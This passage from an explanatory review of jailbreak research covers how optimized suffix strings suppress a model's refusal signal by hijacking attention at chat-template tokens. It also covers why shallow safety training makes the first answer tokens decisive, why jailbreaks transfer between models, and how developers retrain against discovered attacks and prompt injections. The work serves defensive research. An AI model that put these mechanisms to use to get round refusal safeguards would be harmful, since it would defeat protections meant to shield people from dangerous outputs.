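Vicuna's large coefficient for refusal connectivity also calls for some caution. The regression includes harmful requests that Vicuna answers even without a string, and part of the coefficient may reflect those requests.

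A regression can't show that the push causes the success, because the push is only observed during the run, and another change that accompanies it could be the cause. The interventions by Arditi and colleagues make a causal role plausible, because directly moving a model's activations along this direction changes whether it refuses.

### Why the topic of the request matters little

Ball and colleagues found that a string was only slightly more likely to work on a request similar to the one it was made for (for example, if both were about explosives). They measured how similar the two requests were using either the model's own activations or a separate language model. Greater similarity went with more success on every model, but with 990,000 observations even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Similarity alone explained between 0% and 4.8% of the variation in success.

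The regressions explained much more once they accounted for how easy each request is to jailbreak and how powerful each string is. Some strings failed on the request the team had made them for but worked on others.

A string that weakens a general refusal signal can work on any request whose refusal depends on that signal, which helps to explain why one string can work across many topics. It will fail mainly where the signal is too strong or the string weakens it too little. If the string instead changed how the model understands a particular topic, its success should depend heavily on the topic.

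Ball and colleagues also tested strings made on one model against another. Strings made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the two models can't fully explain how well strings transfer, since it is the same in both directions. For the strings that went from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression again linked success to a larger push and lower refusal connectivity. Too few of Qwen's strings worked on Llama 3.2 to find any significant relationship.

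### The last tokens before the answer

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov et al., 2025) studies how adding a string produces the push, using 1,200 strings of the kind that Zou and colleagues introduced. The June 2025 version covers models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

The team used two standard methods for tracing cause and effect in a network. In attention blocking, they stop one group of tokens from attending to another and check whether the attack still works. If it fails, the attack needed that connection. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the outcome changes. If it does, those activations carry information that affects the outcome. The experiments traced the attack to the flow of information from the string to the last chat-template tokens before the answer. The paper calls this mechanism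 "shallow" because it operates so close to the start of the answer.

To compare strings, the team needed a number for how strongly each one controls these template tokens. The dominance score provides it. Attention output is a sum over earlier tokens, so one can separate the part that comes from the string from the part that comes from everything else. Let *Y*ᵢ be the total attention output at template token *i*, and let *Y*ₛ→ᵢ be the part contributed by the string's tokens *S*. A simple score of this kind is

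$$D_S=\frac{\langle Y_{S\to i},\,Y_i\rangle}{\|Y_i\|^2}$$

The score is the string's share of the total, measured along the total's direction. If the string contributes (3, 1) and all other tokens together contribute (1, 1), the total is (4, 2). The string's score is (3·4 + 1·2)/20 = 0.7, and the other tokens' score is 0.3. The scores always add up to 1, though a score is negative if its contribution points against the total.

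Jailbreak strings dominated the template tokens to an unusual degree, which the paper calls hijacking. Strings that hijacked more strongly also worked on more requests. When a string supplies most of what the template tokens receive, the request has little influence on them, whatever it is about.

The team also tested the link by suppressing the hijacking. Attack success fell by at least half, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that the strings are much less effective without the hijacking. But some attacks still succeeded, so either the suppression was incomplete or the strings have other effects.

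Other work suggests that these template tokens matter. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a simple classifier using a model's activations could tell harmful text from harmless text much better at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn than at the tokens of the answer itself. Even when these markers were inserted in the middle of a harmful answer, the activations there clearly showed the harm. If a model's assessment of a conversation is concentrated at these tokens, a string that dominates them interferes at a particularly sensitive point.

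*From Stories to Features* (2026) examined activations at the last special token before the answer, using a set of vectors that each represent a concept. Across models, jailbreak strings moved the activations toward concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". A string that looks like noise to people therefore has a fairly consistent effect that people can describe.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a link between the attention findings and the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content justifies, often a punctuation mark or the token that opens every input. The paper reports that the tokens in jailbreak strings tend to become sinks, and that each sink changes the residual stream slightly along the refusal direction. Over many layers, these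 changes add up and suppress the refusal signal. On this account, the hijacking of attention and the suppression of refusal are stages of one process. Weakening the sinks cut attack success by 84% in the best case.

### Why the first words of the answer decide so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. This probably explains how an effect at a few tokens just before the answer can change an answer hundreds of words long.

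The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* splits into the probability of its first token and that of the rest:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_2,h_3,\dots\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor, the probability that the answer starts in a compliant way. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is still 0.9, the model will almost never give the harmful answer. But if a string raises the first factor to 0.8, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.72, without any change in how the model continues after it starts.

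Qi and colleagues found several signs that real models are like this. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The researchers then made the base version, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with a refusal phrase. This reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the opening more likely.

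The researchers also fed the same harmful answers to the trained and base versions and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it writes itself, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training has almost no chance to correct what it would write after a harmful opening.

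If refusal depends so much on the opening of the answer, a string only needs to affect the model briefly. The activations at the template tokens determine the answer's first word, and that word makes the following ones more likely. This would explain why the shallow mechanism Ben-Tov and colleagues found is enough to suppress refusal.

If shallow training is part of the problem, deeper training should make the strings less effective, and Qi and colleagues tested this. They further trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of jailbreak strings fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one standard set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. In a comparison of general helpfulness against a fixed older model, the model's win rate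 fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Depth clearly matters, but roughly one in five attacks with the strings still succeeded against the retrained model. When the opening of a harmful answer was already in place, the model produced harmful answers in fewer than 5% of cases. Since it recovered quite well from a bad start, the strings probably do more than change the first few words.

Developers can also deepen safety training by changing the order in which a model sees its training examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 with a standard method to 9.0 with the reordered examples. Shallow safety training is therefore a feature of common methods, not a fixed property of language models.

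### Is there only one direction?

Later studies have found more structure in refusal than the single signal described so far. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet pushing activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, with models refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, with others that shape the style of each kind of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that there are whole families of directions that can each control refusal.

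These results cast more doubt on Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal than on the explanation of how jailbreak strings work, because a string could still succeed by suppressing the shared core.

Arditi and colleagues found that a jailbreak string made harmful requests look like harmless ones along the refusal direction, but they point out that Zou, Phan and colleagues found in 2023 that such strings barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if harm and refusal are separate signals, because a jailbreak can then suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Minionese* describes evidence for this separation from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted the two directions at different tokens and showed that each has its own effect.

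*HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge in some layers of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, they diverge most in the late layers. The researchers suggest that some jailbreaks exploit this by lowering the refusal signal without changing the harm signal. This is only a hypothesis so far. If it is correct, a detector that reads the harm signal could still flag a request that the model failed to refuse.

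*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested the effect of removing a refusal direction, computed from ordinary English, from Llama 3.2 3B. The removal reversed 22% to 30% of refusals of ordinary English requests, but only 0% to 2% of refusals of requests in altered spelling. The model must therefore refuse the altered requests partly by some other means, and measuring a jailbreak's push along the English direction may not show much about its effect on them. Not every change of input has the same result, since removing the direction computed from Arabic reversed 51% of the model's English refusals.

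### Do other jailbreaks work the same way?

Nearly all the evidence about pushes and hijacking comes from short optimized strings, and readable templates might work differently. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop, compared these two kinds of jailbreak with many others.

In one study, researchers assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 types and ran them on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the activation at the last token of the prompt and predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. When the training data included every type, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

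The team then trained the probes with one jailbreak type left out at a time and tested them on the missing type. The probes often failed to recognize it. For four of the five models, average accuracy on the missing types was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. If all jailbreaks changed the same internal feature, a probe trained on nine successful types should also recognize the tenth, so Kirch and colleagues conclude that different types rely on different features.

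The exception was Ministral 8B, where accuracy averaged 74% to 79%. According to the team, this model has had no explicit safety training. Different jailbreaks may defeat different parts of what safety training adds, and a model without that training would have fewer parts to defeat, but one model isn't enough evidence to tell.

Another explanation is that the probes learned to recognize types of jailbreak rather than detect why a jailbreak worked. Some types succeeded far more often than others, so a probe could score well on known types just by identifying the type. Such a probe would fail on a new type even if all the types shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes could not find.

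The probes did detect something that affects behavior. Shifting the models' activations toward what a probe associated with failed jailbreaks reduced compliance with 100 plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8% on average when the probe could represent curved boundaries. With a probe limited to a single direction, compliance fell only to 15.2%. A single direction, like the refusal direction, may capture only part of what affects compliance.

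*Attention Slipping* (2025) supports a more unified view, proposing that jailbreaks of several types, including readable ones, all reduce the model's attention to the harmful request. Two existing defenses worked better the more they restored this attention. The study and the probe results don't strictly contradict each other, because attention to the request can fall for many reasons, with different effects on the activations. A role-playing story and a meaningless string might both weaken the refusal signal yet produce quite different probe results.

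For strings, then, the account is fairly strong, since measurements and interventions by several teams agree. For templates it is mostly a plausible extension.

These findings may also not hold for larger or newer models. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they examined a jailbreak string only on a model with 1.8 billion. The largest model in Ball and colleagues' study has 13 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because the developers don't release the parameters needed to read and change the activations.

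## Why the same string can work on another model

A string that suppresses refusal in one model will work on another only if the second model has a similar weakness. Researchers have proposed three reasons why models might share a weakness: they may represent text in similar ways, they may learn the same fragile patterns from similar training data, or their safety training may leave the same kinds of request uncovered. All three can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about which models will share a jailbreak and what a developer can do about it.

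### Fragile features

The explanation from training data began with image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use the word "feature" for any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. In the two-class case, where the correct label *y* is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change δ to the input:

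$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a slight alteration to the image can flip the feature. An example might be a faint texture that people don't notice but that usually appears in photos of cats. Standard training rewards a classifier for using anything that helps predict the label, including these fragile features. Two classifiers trained on similar images will probably learn many of the same ones, and an alteration that flips those shared features will then fool both.

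To check that fragile features carry real information, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new classifier trained only on these images correctly labeled 63.3% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Guessing would get about 10%.

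The team then trained networks of five different designs on a similar set, in which each class always received the same wrong label. Alterations made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set. This result is consistent with transfer depending on shared fragile features, although five designs are a small sample.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a different reason for the fragility. A network often represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. This is called superposition. If each concept *i* is active with strength *a*ᵢ along the direction **v**ᵢ, then reading concept *j* from the activation **h** gives

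$$\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf v_j)$$

The reading for one concept includes the sum of the interference from the other concepts. Suppose three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5, so activating one concept with strength 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. An attack can combine many of these side effects.

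On this account, attacks transfer between networks that arrange their concepts similarly, and the arrangement depends on which concepts occur together in the training data. The team tested this on small networks that differed only in their random starting values. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the data had no correlations between concepts, 33% when concepts came in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all of them. The team also found consistent interference patterns in image classifiers but did not study language models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that interference could also explain why the classifiers in the 2019 study learned something useful from apparently wrong labels.

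The closest parallel in text is the learned shortcuts that Wallace and colleagues' triggers partly exploited. But a chat model learns to refuse mainly in a later stage of training, on much less data, and that stage may have weaknesses of its own.

### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. One is mismatched generalization. General training teaches a model to handle a much wider range of inputs than safety training covers, so the model may be able to follow a harmful request in an unfamiliar form without having learned to refuse it. The other is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some prompts bring these objectives into conflict, so that the model complies instead of refusing.

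Neither failure requires two models to have similar activations. Developers who use similar methods and similar safety examples will probably leave similar gaps, and one developer can close a gap that another leaves open. In an early example, Wei and colleagues found that a popular role-playing template got GPT-4 to answer 75% of 32 harmful requests but got Claude v1.3 to answer none. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude still had other gaps, since every request got an answer with at least one of the 28 jailbreaks tested.

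Meade and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on the safety training method, which also fits this explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalization from attacks outside the range of a model's safety training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models.

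### Similar representations

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, June 2025) tested whether models that represent text similarly are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The study used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 known jailbreak methods, only a few of which use optimized strings, to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs. Each model answered each input ten times, giving about two million answers in total, and a model judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

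If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores of one model's ten answers to one input, then

$$\text{strength}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j,\qquad \text{success}=\max(s_1,\dots,s_{10})$$

An input that gets one answer scored 0.9 and nine refusals has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Strength measures how reliably the attacker's existing jailbreak works on the source model, while success measures whether it can work at all on the target model. The difference is often large. For nearly one in five inputs, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

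To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, four fifths of the way through the layers, and linked each prompt to the 100 others with the nearest activations. If *G* and *G*′ are the two models' sets of links, their similarity is

$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

or the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A small example has four prompts, each linked to its single nearest neighbor:

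| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem | Birthday card | Birthday card |
| Birthday card | Poem | Cake recipe |

The models share three links and each has one of its own, for a total of five different links, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Because the measure uses only which prompts are neighbors, it can compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. The harmless prompts are meant to keep refusal itself out of the comparison.

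For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target), counting a success score of at least 0.5 as a jailbreak. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random input that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a random input that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each pair, they calculated the AUROC with each model as the source and averaged the two values.

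More similar pairs of models tended to have higher AUROCs, and no highly similar pair had a low one. Some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROCs, so models can share jailbreaks without being very similar by this measure. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The paper plots the trend but gives no correlation coefficient. The researchers also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

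A high AUROC means that the same inputs tend to work on both models, even if few inputs work. If only 1% of the inputs jailbreak the target, its AUROC can still be near 1, provided those inputs are also the strongest on the source. Averaging the two directions also hides asymmetries like the one Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

The correlation doesn't prove that similar representations cause transfer, because models from one family usually also share training data and safety methods. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's harmless answers, and jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the other. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors per prompt to about 59, out of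 100. (If two models share *x* neighbors on average, their similarity is *x*/(200 − *x*).)

This is causal evidence because the researchers made the change themselves and compared the same pair of models before and after it. The target model did not change, so a shared history between the two models can't explain the increase. The trained model's data also included none of the target's responses to harmful requests, so it could not have simply copied the target's refusals.

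It is less certain that the similarity was the cause, because the training could have changed other things too. If the training made the model harder to jailbreak, the few jailbreaks that remained strong might be ones that work on most models anyway. Training the model on answers from an unrelated third model would help rule this out. Transfer and similarity also did not rise together, as similarity jumped early in training and then leveled off. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. The result is also compatible with shared fragile features, since a model trained on another's answers has in effect seen data more like the other's.

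The version published at ICLR 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks built around a persona transferred far more often than those that used ciphers. Its explanation is that natural-language jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. But some models may simply be unable to read the cipher. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow encoded requests that GPT-4 answered.

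Models may also have similar refusal mechanisms. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that a single direction summarized refusals of harmful requests about equally well in three models (73.5% to 79.7%). *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports that representations of refusal correspond between models across eight pairs. Such similarity would help strings in particular work on other models, because strings work by weakening the refusal signal.

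### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

Gupta and colleagues found that an attack that directly changes one model's activations usually doesn't work on other models, though one might expect it to if the models have similar representations. They use this finding to explain why text jailbreaks transfer and image jailbreaks don't.

Their argument starts with a network that turns an input *x* into activations φ(*x*) and reads its output from them with a vector **w**, so that *f*(*x*) = **w** · φ(*x*). A second network represents everything in different coordinates, given by an invertible matrix *Q*, and adjusts its reading vector to match:

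$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf w}=Q^{\top}\mathbf w,\qquad \tilde f(x)=\mathbf w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector **δ** directly to the activations, the first network's output changes by **w** · **δ**, but the second's changes by **w** · *Q***δ**. For example, if **w** and **δ** are both (1, 0) and *Q* is a rotation by 90 degrees, the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change.

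For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(π*H*)) times as large as on the first, and is equally likely to go in either direction. With 4,096 dimensions, typical of a small language model, that is about 1.2%.

The experiments largely followed this pattern. In ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, altered images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made for, or slightly less often. Changes to one classifier's activations rarely fooled the others. With independently developed language models, attacks that fed vectors directly into one model mostly failed on the others.

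Attacks of this kind did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama model with different amounts and kinds of further training. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Some of the independent pairs still scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations, so models can have much the same structure in different coordinates.

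This also reconciles the results with those of Angell and colleagues, whose neighbor measure doesn't depend on coordinates either. A text jailbreak doesn't need to match the target model's coordinates, because the target converts the text into its own activations.

In the vision-language models that Gupta and colleagues studied, a component specific to each model converts images into vectors for the language model, so an image jailbreak behaves more like an attack on activations than a text jailbreak does. Text jailbreaks made for two of these models worked on others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing a vision component made little difference. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a revised abstract, stresses that text enters through a shared tokenizer. But models from different companies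 often split text into different tokens, so strictly speaking they share only the text.

The proof assumes that both networks compute exactly the same function, which no two independent language models do. It explains why text jailbreaks can transfer, but not how often they will. That depends on how similarly the two models respond to the text, which depends in turn on their data, representations and safety training.

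### Larger models

Jailbreaks should transfer better between larger models if similar representations cause transfer and larger models represent text more alike. The second assumption comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

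Later studies have narrowed this claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected several similarity measures for inflated scores. After the correction, more capable language models still matched vision models more closely on which items are neighbors, but the study found little evidence that their overall geometry converges. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that even the neighbor trend weakens greatly on a much larger test set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this weakening to the measure, because adding items while keeping the number of neighbors fixed makes the test stricter. Angell and colleagues' scores can be compared with each other, because they all use the same prompts, but not with scores from other studies.

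Direct evidence on how model size affects transfer is mixed. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had average transfer rates of 56.5% to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, 50.2% to a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 24.0% to an 11-billion-parameter Llama. Rates were lowest for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This may be because these commercial models have better safety training or because they represent text differently from a small Qwen. Outsiders can't check how they represent text.

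The direction of transfer also matters. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the largest open model was much less vulnerable to jailbreaks found on other models. In a public competition to attack AI agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. As with Llama 3.2 and Qwen, similarity alone can't explain this, but differences in attack strength and target robustness can. Competitions may also overstate transfer, because participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on others, as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) notes about a later competition.

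Wei and colleagues expected larger models to have new gaps in their safety training, because that training has to cover each new ability. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes a defense that relies on jailbreaks for large models also working on small ones. If Wei and colleagues are right, this defense would miss jailbreaks that the small model is unable to follow.

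### Newer models

If transfer depends on gaps in safety training, a jailbreak should stop working when a developer closes the gap it exploits, even if the new model otherwise resembles the old one. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models by searching automatically for attacks on each and trying them on the others. The attacks obtained harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were made for, but 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. Gemma 4, the newest, was the least vulnerable to attacks made for other generations, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

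Many of the transferred attacks avoided a refusal without getting a harmful answer. On Gemma 3, 44% to 46% of them avoided refusal, and on Gemma 4, 14% to 18% did. The count of harmful answers is also uncertain, because a larger model that checked some of the judge's verdicts confirmed 74% of the answers labeled harmful, and the two judges agreed only weakly except on refusals.

These results fit the idea that Google closed some gaps, but Mitra did not measure how similar the generations are, and the models also differ in size. A new release doesn't guarantee such an improvement. The jailbreak published for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

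If the fragile-feature explanation is right, jailbreaks will keep transferring to new models for as long as companies train on similar text. A proper test would be to train language models on deliberately different data and compare their weaknesses, as Stevinson and colleagues did with their small networks. The studies of Gemma and DeepSeek used finished models, so they can't separate the effect of training data from that of safety training.

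### Reasoning models

Predictions are less clear for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two models might represent a prompt almost identically and still reach different decisions after reasoning. Angell and colleagues' measure would not capture this difference, because it uses the activation at the end of the prompt. On Wei and colleagues' account, reasoning could help a model recognize a disguised harmful request, but could also help it follow requests in forms that safety training never covered.

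In *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026), attacks transferred between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1 about 90% of the time on one set of questions, but from Qwen2.5-Max to OpenAI's o4-mini 40% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger safety training at OpenAI. They used ordinary question-answering datasets rather than lists of harmful requests, so the rates may not apply to jailbreaks that seek dangerous information.

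The template test on 23 models offers a more controlled comparison, because it ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning settings. The template worked on fewer cyberattack requests at the higher setting. If the setting changed only the amount of reasoning, the model had the same training data and safety training in both runs, so none of the three explanations can account for the difference without a further claim about what happens during reasoning.

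## Retraining the model on discovered jailbreaks

If a jailbreak works because safety training left a gap, the developer can try to close the gap by training the model on the jailbreak. This method, called adversarial training, teaches a model to behave correctly on inputs made to defeat it. It has known failures, in which the model may learn an attack's wording but keep the underlying weakness, forget earlier fixes, or start refusing harmless requests.

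### From a discovered jailbreak to a new release

Retraining starts with collecting attacks from human testers, automated attackers, published research and attempts against live products. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a full loop of attack and retraining on a model that already had strong jailbreak defenses. They took strategies from ten published papers and had an attacker model develop new jailbreaks from them, using 4,000 harmful requests.

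Each attempt then needs a label for whether it succeeded. Wang and colleagues used a safety classifier to decide whether an answer was harmful, and a larger language model to correct the classifier's mistakes. Labeling errors matter more here than in a benchmark, because the model learns from them. If a judge marks a harmless exchange as a successful jailbreak, training on it teaches the model to refuse a harmless request.

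A model can generalize little from one jailbreak paired with one request, so developers generate variants. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5. To stop prompt injections that make the model send a user's private data to an attacker, the team generated many thousands of successful attack texts and placed them in conversations with varied tools, histories and kinds of private data.

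The developer next pairs each attack with a good answer, which for jailbreaks is usually a refusal. Wang and colleagues had another model write the refusals, and put an extra instruction before each jailbreak in case the jailbreak worked on that model too. For prompt injection a refusal would be wrong, because the user has asked for something harmless. Shi and colleagues therefore added a warning about private data to the prompt and kept the answers in which the model ignored the attack and finished the user's task. Training on these answers in effect teaches the model to act as if the warning were always there. It also keeps the model close to how it usually answers, which lowers the risk of making it worse at other things.

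The training set also needs harmless material, or the model could do well in training by refusing everything. Wang and colleagues mixed in 20,000 ordinary chats and XSTest, a test set with many harmless prompts that look dangerous. Fine-tuning on the mixture adjusts the model's parameters to make the good answers more probable.

Before release, regression tests check whether the update broke anything that used to work. Wang and colleagues tested the updated model on six known attack types, new attacks on 100 requests held out of training, five attack types that the attacker had not used as starting points, and ten ordinary skills such as coding and arithmetic. After two rounds, the attacker's success rate had fallen from 73% to 7%. Role play and fictional scenarios, the most common successful strategy in the first round, made up less than 5% of successes in the second.

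After retraining a model, a company that runs it on its own servers can replace the old version for everyone. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an update. After an automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in the Atlas browser, OpenAI retrained the agent and sent the new version to all Atlas users.

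### The objective

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give the standard objective of adversarial training. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a prompt, *y* for an answer, and *q* for the real-world distribution of prompts and answers. The attacker may change the prompt by any *δ* in the permitted set Δ. The loss ℒ is high when the model behaves badly. The inner maximization finds the change that raises the current model's loss the most, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss on average. Each adjustment makes the old attacks less effective, so training alternates between the two steps.

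For jailbreaks, Hu and colleagues let *y* be a harmful answer and *r* a refusal, and use the loss

$$\mathcal L_\theta(x+\delta,y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)$$

The loss is the logarithm of how many times more probable the harmful answer is than the refusal. If an attack makes the harmful answer four times as probable as the refusal, the loss is log 4, or about 1.4. If training reverses the ratio, the loss falls to about −1.4.

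A model that refuses every prompt would score very well on this loss. The researchers therefore add a penalty, calculated on ordinary chats, for moving away from the original model *θ*₀:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ordinary}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term *D*ₖₗ is zero if both models give every possible answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight *λ* sets how much preserving ordinary behavior counts relative to resisting attacks.

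In practice, developers can only approximate this objective. They can't try every possible text, so they train on the best attacks that the search finds. They don't have the distribution *q* either, so they use a finite list of prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on the search for attacks but neglected the list of prompts.

### Early methods

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, introduced an adversarial training method that *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) identifies as Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. The method resisted the optimized strings of Zou and colleagues better than any other defense at the time. But training constantly needs new strings, and finding them takes a lot of computation because it requires testing many candidates.

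*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) avoids this search by attacking the model's activations. If *f* is the part of the model that turns text into activations and *g* the part that turns activations into an answer, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

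Activations are numbers, so researchers can use calculus to find directly which small change *δ* raises the loss most. Each prompt in the training data comes with a harmful answer that the attack should produce and a harmless one that the model should give instead. Users cannot change the activations of a hosted model, but researchers hope that a model that resists such changes will also resist text attacks.

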